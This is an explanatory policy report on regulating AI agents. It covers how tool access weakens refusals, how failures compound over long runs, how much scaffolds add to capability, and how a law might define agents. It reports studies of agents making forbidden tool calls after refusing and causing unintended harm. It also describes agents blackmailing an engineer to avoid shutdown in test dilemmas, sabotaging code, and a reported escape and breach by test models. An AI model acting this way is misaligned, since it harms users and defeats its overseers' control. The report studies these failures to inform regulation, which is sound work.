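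Even tools that only look things up can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models alone, with Wikipedia and with web search. On one set of harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 96% alone, 85% with Wikipedia and 85–89% with web search, depending on the scaffold. The smaller Qwen 2.5 model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 68% with Wikipedia and to 55–82% with web search. Adding safety instructions to the scaffold often raised refusals, but not always. With Wikipedia, the instructions raised the refusal rate from 86% to 97% for Llama 3.2 but lowered it from 85% to 76% for GPT-4o-mini.

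### Tests on recent models

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled comparison. They gave 11 models harmful requests that combined text with an image, such as a picture of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. Each model answered once without tools and once in a loop where it could zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it. The tools were unrelated to the requested harm. Another model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments matched those of human judges 97% of the time.

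All 11 models refused less often when they had tools. The average rate of failed refusals across three benchmarks rose by 5.7 percentage points. The results for six of the models follow.

| Model | Failed refusals without tools | Failed refusals with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
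| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

The effect of tools is real but modest compared with the differences between models. GPT-5.4 with tools failed less often than every other model in the table without tools, except Claude Opus 4.6. Replacing GLM-5V-Turbo with GPT-5.4 would reduce harmful answers more than taking away GLM-5V-Turbo's tools. Newer models are not always safer, since Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 both with and without tools.

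Takehi and colleagues also tested some simpler explanations. The effect barely changed when they reworded the prompt or replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. Failed refusals were at 34.2% with the fake tool and 34.0% with the working one. Calling tools therefore seems to matter more than what the tools return. But the experiment measured only the final written answers, so it would miss any harm an agent did before writing one.

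In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests in matched versions, one for chat and one for a model with tools that could, for example, change a student's grade or start a wire transfer. They tested five open-weight models and checked the tool calls against a list of 20 forbidden actions. In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. When given tools, Command R 7B made a forbidden call on 10% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Qwen3-14B did so on 52%. The other three models fell in between.

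This measure does not show whether the models were more dangerous with tools overall, because it counts chat refusals that became forbidden actions but ignores requests where the model complied in chat and then did nothing with tools. Gemma 3 27B failed to refuse 37% of the requests in chat but made a forbidden call for only 17% of them. Three of the five models made forbidden calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, partly because models often made no tool call at all. The wording also differed, since the version with tools told the model which tools to use.

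The experiment is better evidence that chat tests poorly predict how models behave with tools. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-14B each refused about three-quarters of the requests in chat. With tools, Llama made forbidden calls on 23% of the requests it refused in chat, and Qwen did so on 52%. A regulator with only the chat results would have rated the two models as equally safe.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is linked to refusal. The pattern was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and in all five, weaker activity predicted forbidden calls. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of forbidden calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. An intervention strong enough to eliminate nearly all forbidden calls also suppressed harmless ones or damaged output quality. The pattern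 may therefore be more useful as a warning of forbidden calls than as a way to prevent them.

A model can refuse a request and still act on it in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for handling sensitive information, such as patient records, and made mostly jailbreak-style requests for it. Of their 17,420 runs, 13,533 used requests that the models should have refused. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call and ended with a written refusal in 21% of such runs. The researchers scored the last message after the tool calls had finished, so in some cases the model may have looked up the information before refusing, which would be too late if the call had made a payment or sent an email.

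The same experiment shows that a scaffold can strengthen safety. One version of the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain when it could not comply. This raised the share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2, and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another version, which encouraged the models to use tools freely, lowered the shares to 16% and 74%. Software that blocked forbidden calls did not detectably change how often the models attempted them, but it reduced leaks of personal data. It would therefore be a mistake for a law to treat every scaffold as a threat to safety tuning, because a scaffold's instructions and checks can do much to support it.

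Other tests confirm that results vary widely between models. *ForesightSafety-SAGE (2026)* reports attacks on agents built with 12 models. The attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and more than 70% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The safer and riskier groups each included open-weight and closed models, so a rule that restricted only agents built on open-weight models would restrict some of the safer agents and miss some of the riskier ones.

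### How failures add up over a long run

Small failure rates matter more when an agent takes many steps. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of a safety failure, independent of every other step. The chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of failing at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk of a 1,000-step run below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the failure rate to about one step in 100,000.

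Steps in a real run are not independent. They share the same model, the same goal and much of the same text, so failures are likely to cluster. Suppose nine runs in ten carry no risk, while in the tenth each step has a 1% chance of failure. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only about 10% of 1,000-step runs would contain any failure, and those runs would average about ten failures each.

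*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) offers some evidence that unsafe behavior clusters on particular tasks. It tested computer-use agents on 300 tasks. On 79 of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus both behaved unsafely in all three runs. On some others, Sonnet was unsafe every time and Opus refused every time. Developers can study and train against repeated failures like these more easily than random ones. But every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can use it against many customers.

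Repeated attempts can make an agent riskier than its refusal rate on a single attempt suggests. Chiang and colleagues saw agents refuse a request and then carry it out later in the same run. In a chat, the model usually does nothing more after a refusal until the user writes again. But an agent's scaffold may call the model again without waiting for the user, and each call gives the model another chance to comply.

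The failure rate can also change during a run. In the image tests by Takehi and colleagues, failed refusals became more common as the number of tool calls increased. This may partly be because a model that is going to refuse has little reason to keep using tools. A more convincing follow-up experiment repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and failed refusals fell by 7.6% on average. This fits the idea that tool results bury the harmful request.

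But a longer history can make an agent safer. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven open-weight models complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as listing files or reading emails, before receiving one of 400 harmful requests. All seven became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B behaved safely for 6% of the harmful requests at the start of a session and for 58% after 20 tasks. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with random text, which suggests that much of it came from the record of ordinary requests.

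These findings may be compatible. Sun and colleagues put the harmful request at the end of a long history, while in the image tests the request came first and the tool results followed. If position explains the difference, the overnight bug-fixer is most exposed to a harmful instruction that arrives early and is followed by a lot of other input. However, neither experiment followed an agent for close to 1,000 steps, and the 63% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate for any product.

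### Harm that nobody asked for

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little when the request is innocent. On *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which gives coding agents harmless tasks that they might complete in a harmful way, recent frontier agents completed more than 95% of tasks on average, but only 37% without causing unintended harm. The researchers curated these tasks, so 37% is not a reliable estimate of how often ordinary coding jobs go well, but the results show that an agent can pass a test of its competence while doing damage.

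*V³AST-Bench* measures competence and safety separately by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless one that requires similar work. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the harmless tasks and caused verified harm in 20.9% of the eligible risky ones. The researchers tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five scaffolds. The choice of scaffold affected safety more for stronger models, while weaker models were vulnerable in every scaffold.

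*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* describes two ways the Claude 4.5 models went wrong after ordinary-looking instructions. Sometimes the agent ran a script without reading it. At other times it read the script and recognised that it was harmful, but did not treat running it as something to refuse. The models had learned not to write harmful material, but this did not fully carry over to running harmful material written by someone else.

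The best-known case of harm that nobody requested is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had broken out of an internal test. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI says the models lacked the type of safeguards it uses for public products, so the incident is weak evidence about fully safeguarded agents.

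### Can better training close the gap?

If the problem comes mainly from missing training examples, developers could perhaps fix it without giving up agents. Kutasov and colleagues tested this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Such misconduct differs from obeying a harmful request because nobody asked the model to do it.

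Training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, misconduct fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Training on a smaller set of ordinary conversations worked equally well. In these, a user described an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice without using tools. The set had one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of near-identical dilemmas, and training on it also led to better results on a broader test of misbehaviour. Training in chat can therefore change what a model does as an agent, provided that the lesson is general enough.

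The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate of misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions to existing safety exercises. This substantially reduced misconduct in the agent dilemmas, even though the tools were useless for the requests in the exercises.

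Other attempts have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained a model on artificial documents about its intended principles, after initial training but before safety tuning. They report that this substantially reduced misconduct by agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related experiment, which compared training on documents about well-behaved AI with training on documents about badly behaved AI. It found no substantial difference in more realistic chat and agent tests. The two teams used different documents and tests, and it is not yet clear which differences explain the results.

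Developers also need ways to tell whether such training has worked. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of research at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) describes growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, because more of the reasoning happens inside the model and is not written out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may therefore find it harder to tell why an agent behaved well on a test and whether it would do so elsewhere.

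Anthropic has used improved safety training since Claude Opus 4.5, but failures have continued. Opus 4.7 still refused less often in the image tests when given tools, and Opus 4.8 caused harm in about a fifth of the eligible risky coding tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) documents four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in frontier models from several companies.

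This record gives regulators good reason to require tests of the complete agent, because neither the model's chat results nor the scaffold's design shows how the two will behave together. It gives them less reason to impose a general ban, because the safety losses differ greatly between models, some scaffolds reduce them, and training has already eliminated one serious form of misconduct in a set of tests. The number of possible combinations would complicate a testing requirement, though. *V³AST-Bench* tested 51 combinations drawn from 11 models and five scaffolds, and a developer can create another by editing a few lines of the system prompt.

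## How much capability does the scaffold add?

A ban on agents reduces dangerous capability only to the extent that the scaffold supplies it. If nearly all the capability came from the underlying model, a ban would mainly make models less convenient to use, and each new model would still be more powerful in a chat window. If scaffolds supply a lot, rules that cover only models will miss it. Published estimates of the scaffold's contribution range from zero to more than 40 percentage points on a benchmark, partly because some researchers compare a model with and without a loop, while others compare a simple loop with an elaborate one. Some comparisons also change the model.

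### Capability from outside the model

Most rules for advanced AI assume that a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computation used to train it. The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities and chooses safeguards before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that this approach works less well as more capability comes from outside the model, because the developer then has to predict what other people will build. They divide these non-model gains into inference, systems and asset gains.

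Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model runs. One technique for increasing this computation let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. This weakens model rules by narrowing the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards could run an open one for longer instead.

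Systems gain is the capability that tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use add to a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people responsible for fixing it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on models add little capability. They are concerned about the minority that add a lot, because building a scaffold costs far less than training a frontier model.

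Asset gain is the capability added by combining a model with something its developer lacked during testing, such as classified data on software flaws or dangerous pathogens. Only a few organisations hold such assets, and secrecy makes the gain hard to measure.

A ban on agents would cover only some of the ways to make a model more capable. A chatbot can reason for longer without using tools, fine-tuning changes the model's weights rather than the scaffold, and a government analyst could paste a secret document into an ordinary prompt.

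An earlier version of the argument came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted improvements on different benchmarks into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computation needed to train a model that performs equally well without the enhancement. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain, *C*′/*C*, was at least 20.

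Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. One agent scaffold, LATS, had a gain above 10 on a set of programming problems, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a basic prompt. Much of the apparent benefit of a scaffold may therefore come from the extra computation it uses on each problem. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also point out that an enhancement may help with only some tasks, as a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas more training tends to help with everything.

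One proposal is a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered hazardous. This would let regulators keep a rule about models while accounting for scaffolds that nobody has built yet. The drawback is that the rule could cover many more models. If it applied to models trained with 10^26 operations, for example, leaving room for a twenty-fold gain would mean lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24.

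Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. They reply that even if this limit stays where it is, better scaffolds and cheaper models let more people reach dangerous capabilities below it. The objection has some support, since Big Sleep and other well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Both points can be true, and which one matters more depends on the threat. For Cohen's long-term planners, the capability of the best system matters most. For fraud or hacking, the number of people who can run a good enough system also matters.

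### Adding a loop

A model in a chat window can suggest a bug fix, but it cannot run the tests. A scaffold that runs the model's commands and returns the output lets it produce a working fix on its own. A developer could run the same commands by hand and paste back the output, and would probably get a similar result more slowly. For work of this kind, a total ban would take away speed and unattended operation more than skill.

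Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much a scaffold adds. WebArena tests web agents on working copies of sites such as shops and discussion forums. In the results that Guo and colleagues collected, GPT-4o completed 13.1% of tasks as a "model only" baseline and between 19.2% and 54.6% in various scaffolds. Llama 3 70B improved only from 7.6% to 10.1%, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.6% to 48.5% in a different scaffold. The systems also differ in their search budgets and sometimes in their training data, so these are not controlled comparisons. The baseline presumably could use the websites too, because WebArena scores many tasks by checking whether the site has changed. So the figures probably don't measure the effect of a loop alone.

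Some scaffolds get good results without an agent loop, in which the model chooses its own next step. Agentless, a program for fixing software bugs, runs a fixed sequence in which the model locates the bug, writes a repair and has it checked. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, Agentless fixed 38.8% of the bugs with GPT-4o, compared with 23.2% for an agent loop called SWE-agent. A ban that covered only agent loops would not have applied to Agentless, even though it fixed more bugs.

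*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) shows even more clearly that a scaffold can add capability without adding autonomy. The study had 11 configurations of AI models write scaffolds to help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer four sets of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Each configuration could see the answers to 5% of the questions and use them to improve its scaffold.

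| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, called directly | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, called directly | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold built by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolded runs | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best of those runs | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

The average scaffold helped more than switching to GPT-5.4, but mostly by taking work away from the model. All the scaffolds forced answers into a valid format, and about half used ordinary code to solve some questions. On one of the four tests, the wording often revealed whether a character had seen a change, and scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 used this to answer every question correctly. This is useful for a known type of question, but it is weak evidence that a scaffold could make a small model generally more capable.

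The gain was also smaller for a stronger model. When five of the builders wrote scaffolds for both models, GPT-5.4-mini improved from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.761 to 0.871. Gemini's score fell slightly on two tests where it had already done well.

None of these question-answering scaffolds needed to act on the outside world, so a total ban on agents would not affect them. To remove their gains, lawmakers would have to prohibit programs that format a model's answers or do part of its reasoning, which would affect much ordinary software.

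### Making the loop more elaborate

A milder law might allow simple loops but prohibit elaborate scaffolds, such as those with planners, teams of sub-agents or specialised tools. How much capability that would remove depends on how much better models perform in elaborate scaffolds than in simple loops. The coding results in the survey by Guo and colleagues seem at first to show a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33.6% of the SWE-bench Verified bugs in one scaffold and 53.6% in another.

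Most of that spread appears to come from a change of model. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, and the survey dates the 33.6% entry to June 2024, before the second version existed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the October upgrade raised the model's score from 33.4% to 49.0%. The table below separates the two versions, using the survey's figures and Anthropic's 33.4%.

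| Model | Scaffold | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Anthropic's two-tool loop | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | SWE-agent | 33.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Anthropic's two-tool loop | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Agentless | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | OpenHands | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | PatchPilot | 53.6% |
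| Claude Opus 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's two-tool loop | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own | 80.9% |

The spread for the October version is 4.6 points, assuming that the survey's undated entries used that version. The lowest-scoring scaffold is very plain. Anthropic gave the model a prompt, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and let it decide how to proceed. OpenHands is a richer system with web browsing and a Python environment, but *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a comparison of the two, found that OpenHands kept Anthropic's prompt unchanged and added a system message.

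The survey also gives a range of 73.2% to 77.6% for the open scaffolds, but this range combines results from Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, so it should not be used to estimate what the scaffold adds. With Opus 4.5 alone, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by only 0.8 points. The amount of reasoning made a bigger difference, raising mini-SWE-agent's score on the same model from 74.4% at a medium setting to 76.8% with extended thinking.

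The comparison matters for a ban because mini-SWE-agent is only roughly 100 lines of Python. It is a simple loop with access to a command line and no special tools, so SWE-bench's maintainers use it to compare models on equal terms. If a law had prohibited OpenHands but allowed mini-SWE-agent, a user of Opus 4.5 would have fixed about one fewer bug in every 125 attempts on this benchmark.

Tests on other tasks give more reason to think that elaborate scaffolds matter. In the best-controlled of these, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace ran the models in a simple loop, in a scaffold where a planner, an actor and a rater work together, and in one that writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly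 in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault at Anthropic's end, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. Some of the gap may also come from the tools, since the simple loop had a web browser while the other two scaffolds had web search. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, which may have made a planner more useful. For GPT-5.5, the same choice of scaffolds made a difference of only about 6 points.

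Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Lawmakers therefore cannot assume that elaborate scaffolds will stop mattering as models improve, at least on difficult tasks.

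METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a different result in February 2026 for two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a person and how often the agent completes tasks of that length. METR usually runs models in its own general-purpose scaffolds, and critics had suggested that the two products would do much better because their developers had put so much work into them.

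METR found no statistically significant difference between its simple loop and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, or between Triframe and Codex with GPT-5. It re-drew samples from its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code won in 50.7% of these samples, effectively a tie, and Codex won in 14.5%. The GPT-5 test does not show that simple loops are just as good, because Codex is itself fairly simple and Triframe is the more elaborate scaffold, with separate sub-agents to advise, propose actions and rate them.

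METR's test may also underestimate the commercial products. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also considered its adaptations of the two products rough, though giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Public results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, are closer to Starace's. Among 20 models tested in at least three scaffolds, Guo and colleagues found a median gap of 13.6 points between a model's best and worst scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. A scaffold of 100 lines of code, such as mini-SWE-agent, is not enough for every job. GPT-5 scored 33.9% in it, compared with 49.6% in Codex.

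These submissions came from different teams with different budgets, and the gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow as more teams enter. The scaffolds also used different amounts of text. With Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness gave the model a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt, while the Terminus 2 scaffold gave it 79,400 and scored 62.9%. A ban on complicated scaffolds might miss part of their advantage, because someone could reproduce that part by running a simple program for longer.

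The largest effects appear in very small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold of about 12,000 lines for models that run on a laptop. A two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.821 with it, compared with 0.271 with the best of three other scaffolds. In the other three, the model often gave up early or never produced the required file. The Mingbird scaffold does not treat a task as finished until it has checked the files. In a separate experiment, switching off most of these checks lowered scores by 0.152.

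Wang and Huang designed both Mingbird and the main set of tasks, and the rival scaffolds were intended for larger models, so the comparison probably favours their system. Even so, it suggests that people using weak models on their own computers would lose the most capability under a ban on elaborate scaffolds. Those people are not the most likely source of a catastrophe, and they would be among the hardest to police.

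### Replacing the model

A newer model can add more capability than a better scaffold. In the table of coding results, replacing the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4, released about seven months later, raised the score by 24 points, from 49.0% to 73.2%, with the same two-tool loop from Anthropic. The older model's scores varied by less than 5 points across scaffolds. The earlier upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had added nearly 16 points in four months.

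However, SWE-bench Verified is now a poor guide to current models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems have entered the data used to train models. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and has estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but frontier models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

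Contamination may cause the coding figures to overstate the benefit of a new model and understate the benefit of a scaffold. A model that has already seen a bug's solution needs less help from its scaffold, and newer models have had more opportunity to see it. Scores near the top of a benchmark also can't differ by much.

Terminal-Bench offers a check on this. The following results, again from Guo and colleagues, cover two models in the same two scaffolds.

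| | Terminus 2 | Codex | Gain from changing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 8.9 points |
| Gain from changing model | 18.8 points | 13.3 points | |

Here the model matters somewhat more than the scaffold, but their effects are much closer in size than in the coding results. The gains also overlap. Starting from GPT-5 in Terminus 2, the gains from changing only the scaffold and only the model add up to 33.2 points, but changing both raised the score by only 27.7. We therefore can't attribute a fixed share of an agent's ability to its scaffold.

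GPT-5.2 in the worse scaffold also beat GPT-5 in the better one. If a law had prohibited the better scaffold, people could have recovered the lost performance by waiting for GPT-5.2. On these figures, a ban on elaborate scaffolds seems more likely to delay capability gains than to prevent them permanently. The delay might still be useful if researchers used it to improve safeguards. The best legal system would also remain behind the best illegal one for as long as better scaffolds improved performance.

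A total ban would do more, because it would stop people from running either model in a loop. But new models also give better answers in chat and do better in fixed programs like Agentless, and a ban on agents would not slow those improvements. If the aim is to limit the most capable systems that anyone can build, the evidence supports rules that cover models as well as agents.

### Could a law single out the elaborate scaffolds?

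The results give lawmakers no simple way to identify the scaffolds that add the most capability. Size is a poor measure, since mini-SWE-agent came close to OpenHands. The number of actions could even be misleading. On Starace's harder questions, the simple loop averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater averaged about 9, and the one that planned everything first averaged about 6, so a limit of ten calls would have affected the simplest scaffold most.

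People can also turn a simple scaffold into an elaborate one without much expertise. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a minimal scaffold on practice tasks, then has a second agent read the records to work out why attempts failed and rewrite the instructions, tools and procedures. Across 13 tests in areas that included software engineering, the resulting scaffolds consistently beat ones designed by people. One change, a check that the agent had not submitted an empty file, raised its success rate at fixing bugs by more than 2%. If simple loops stayed legal, someone could use one to build a banned scaffold.

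A ban on complex scaffolds could outlaw safeguards, as could a careless definition of "scaffold". A law could exempt components that perform checks, but the checks in Mingbird also helped make the model more capable.

Regulators could instead base the rule on the size of the gain. Goemans and colleagues suggest that when a product is significantly more capable than its underlying model, the company that built it should take on some of the testing and safeguards now expected of model developers. A simple loop such as mini-SWE-agent could serve as the baseline. This would exempt most products and cover systems like Big Sleep, although Goemans and colleagues admit that finding the relevant companies among so many would be difficult. The rule would also have to specify the tasks, the tools and how to count faulty runs. With a 20-point threshold, for example, Starace's best scaffold for Opus 4.7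 would need extra testing if faulty runs were excluded, but not if they counted as failures.

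## How could a law define an agentic system?

A threshold based on the size of the gain would require measuring every product. A law could instead describe the systems it restricts, but lawmakers have no settled definition to borrow. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in different ways since the 1970s and that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. Agentless, the program that repairs software in a fixed sequence, arguably fits OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

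Existing proposals define agents by what they do, by the role they leave to people, by a measured property or by capability. The following five cases, all assumed to use the same underlying model, help to compare these definitions.

- A chatbot can search the web before it answers.
- A coding assistant asks the developer before each edit.
- The same assistant runs overnight with that check switched off.
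- Every morning, a script sends the previous day's customer reviews to the model once and emails the reply to a manager.
- A lead agent directs 20 coding agents, and one person supervises them all.

Supporters of a ban would mainly want to reach the overnight assistant and the team.

### What the system does

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government agencies issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the key part of its definition as "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Sinocism's translation makes it clearer that "autonomous" applies to all five functions. That word matters because an ordinary email program also stores information and carries out commands. But the definition doesn't specify how autonomous a system has to be.

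Borderline cases are less of a problem in China than they would be under a ban. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes a policy meant to promote agents as well as regulate them, with rules that are more or less strict depending on how people use the agent. Under a ban, companies would have to know whether a borderline product was legal at all.

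CSET treats its four characteristics (complex goals, complex environments, independent planning and adaptation, and direct action) as matters of degree, which avoids a yes-or-no definition. A program that breaks into a network by itself is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, and an AI that runs a company is more agentic than a personal assistant. A legislator would still have to choose a cut-off and decide whether a high score on one characteristic can make up for a low score on another. An automated trading program, for example, acts directly on a market but may have a very simple goal.

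Researchers have many tests for characteristics like these, but they often measure skill. Lassiter and Bent describe a Tool Dexterity Index that gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent that spent its owner's money freely and badly would score low, so a law that used the index to measure agency would treat it as one of the safer agents.

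### The role left to people

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much the model controls the flow of the program. At the lowest of their five levels, the program only displays the model's reply. At the second, the reply determines which of several prewritten branches runs. At the third, the model selects a function and its inputs. At the fourth, which covers multi-step agents, the model also determines whether the program takes another step and what that step is. At the top level, the model writes new code and the system runs it.

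*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Its five levels would apply to the login bug roughly as follows.

| Level | User's role | Fixing the login bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer looks for the bug and asks for help with particular lines |
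| 2 | Collaborator | The developer and the agent divide the work, and the developer can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and edits, but asks the developer for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the developer only when it is stuck or before a risky step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the developer can only read the log or use an emergency off switch |

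The same model with the same tools could work at any of these levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage depends on the tools the agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

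Industry already uses scales of this kind. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels. It cites the standard levels of driving automation as evidence that such a scale can support regulation. The driving levels are easier to apply, though, because driving is one fairly well-defined activity.

### Can an inspector measure autonomy?

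A developer might describe an agent as level 3 when it really works at level 5, so a regulator would need a way to check. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did this by reading the scaffold's code without running the agent. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

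- what actions the system can take
- how far its environment confines it
- whether its sequence of interactions is fixed, limited or open-ended
- how often it consults a person
- how well people can see what it is doing.

Many of the scores depend on particular settings. AutoGen, for example, has a setting for human input that can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another determines whether the agent's code runs in a container, which keeps it from directly changing the host computer.

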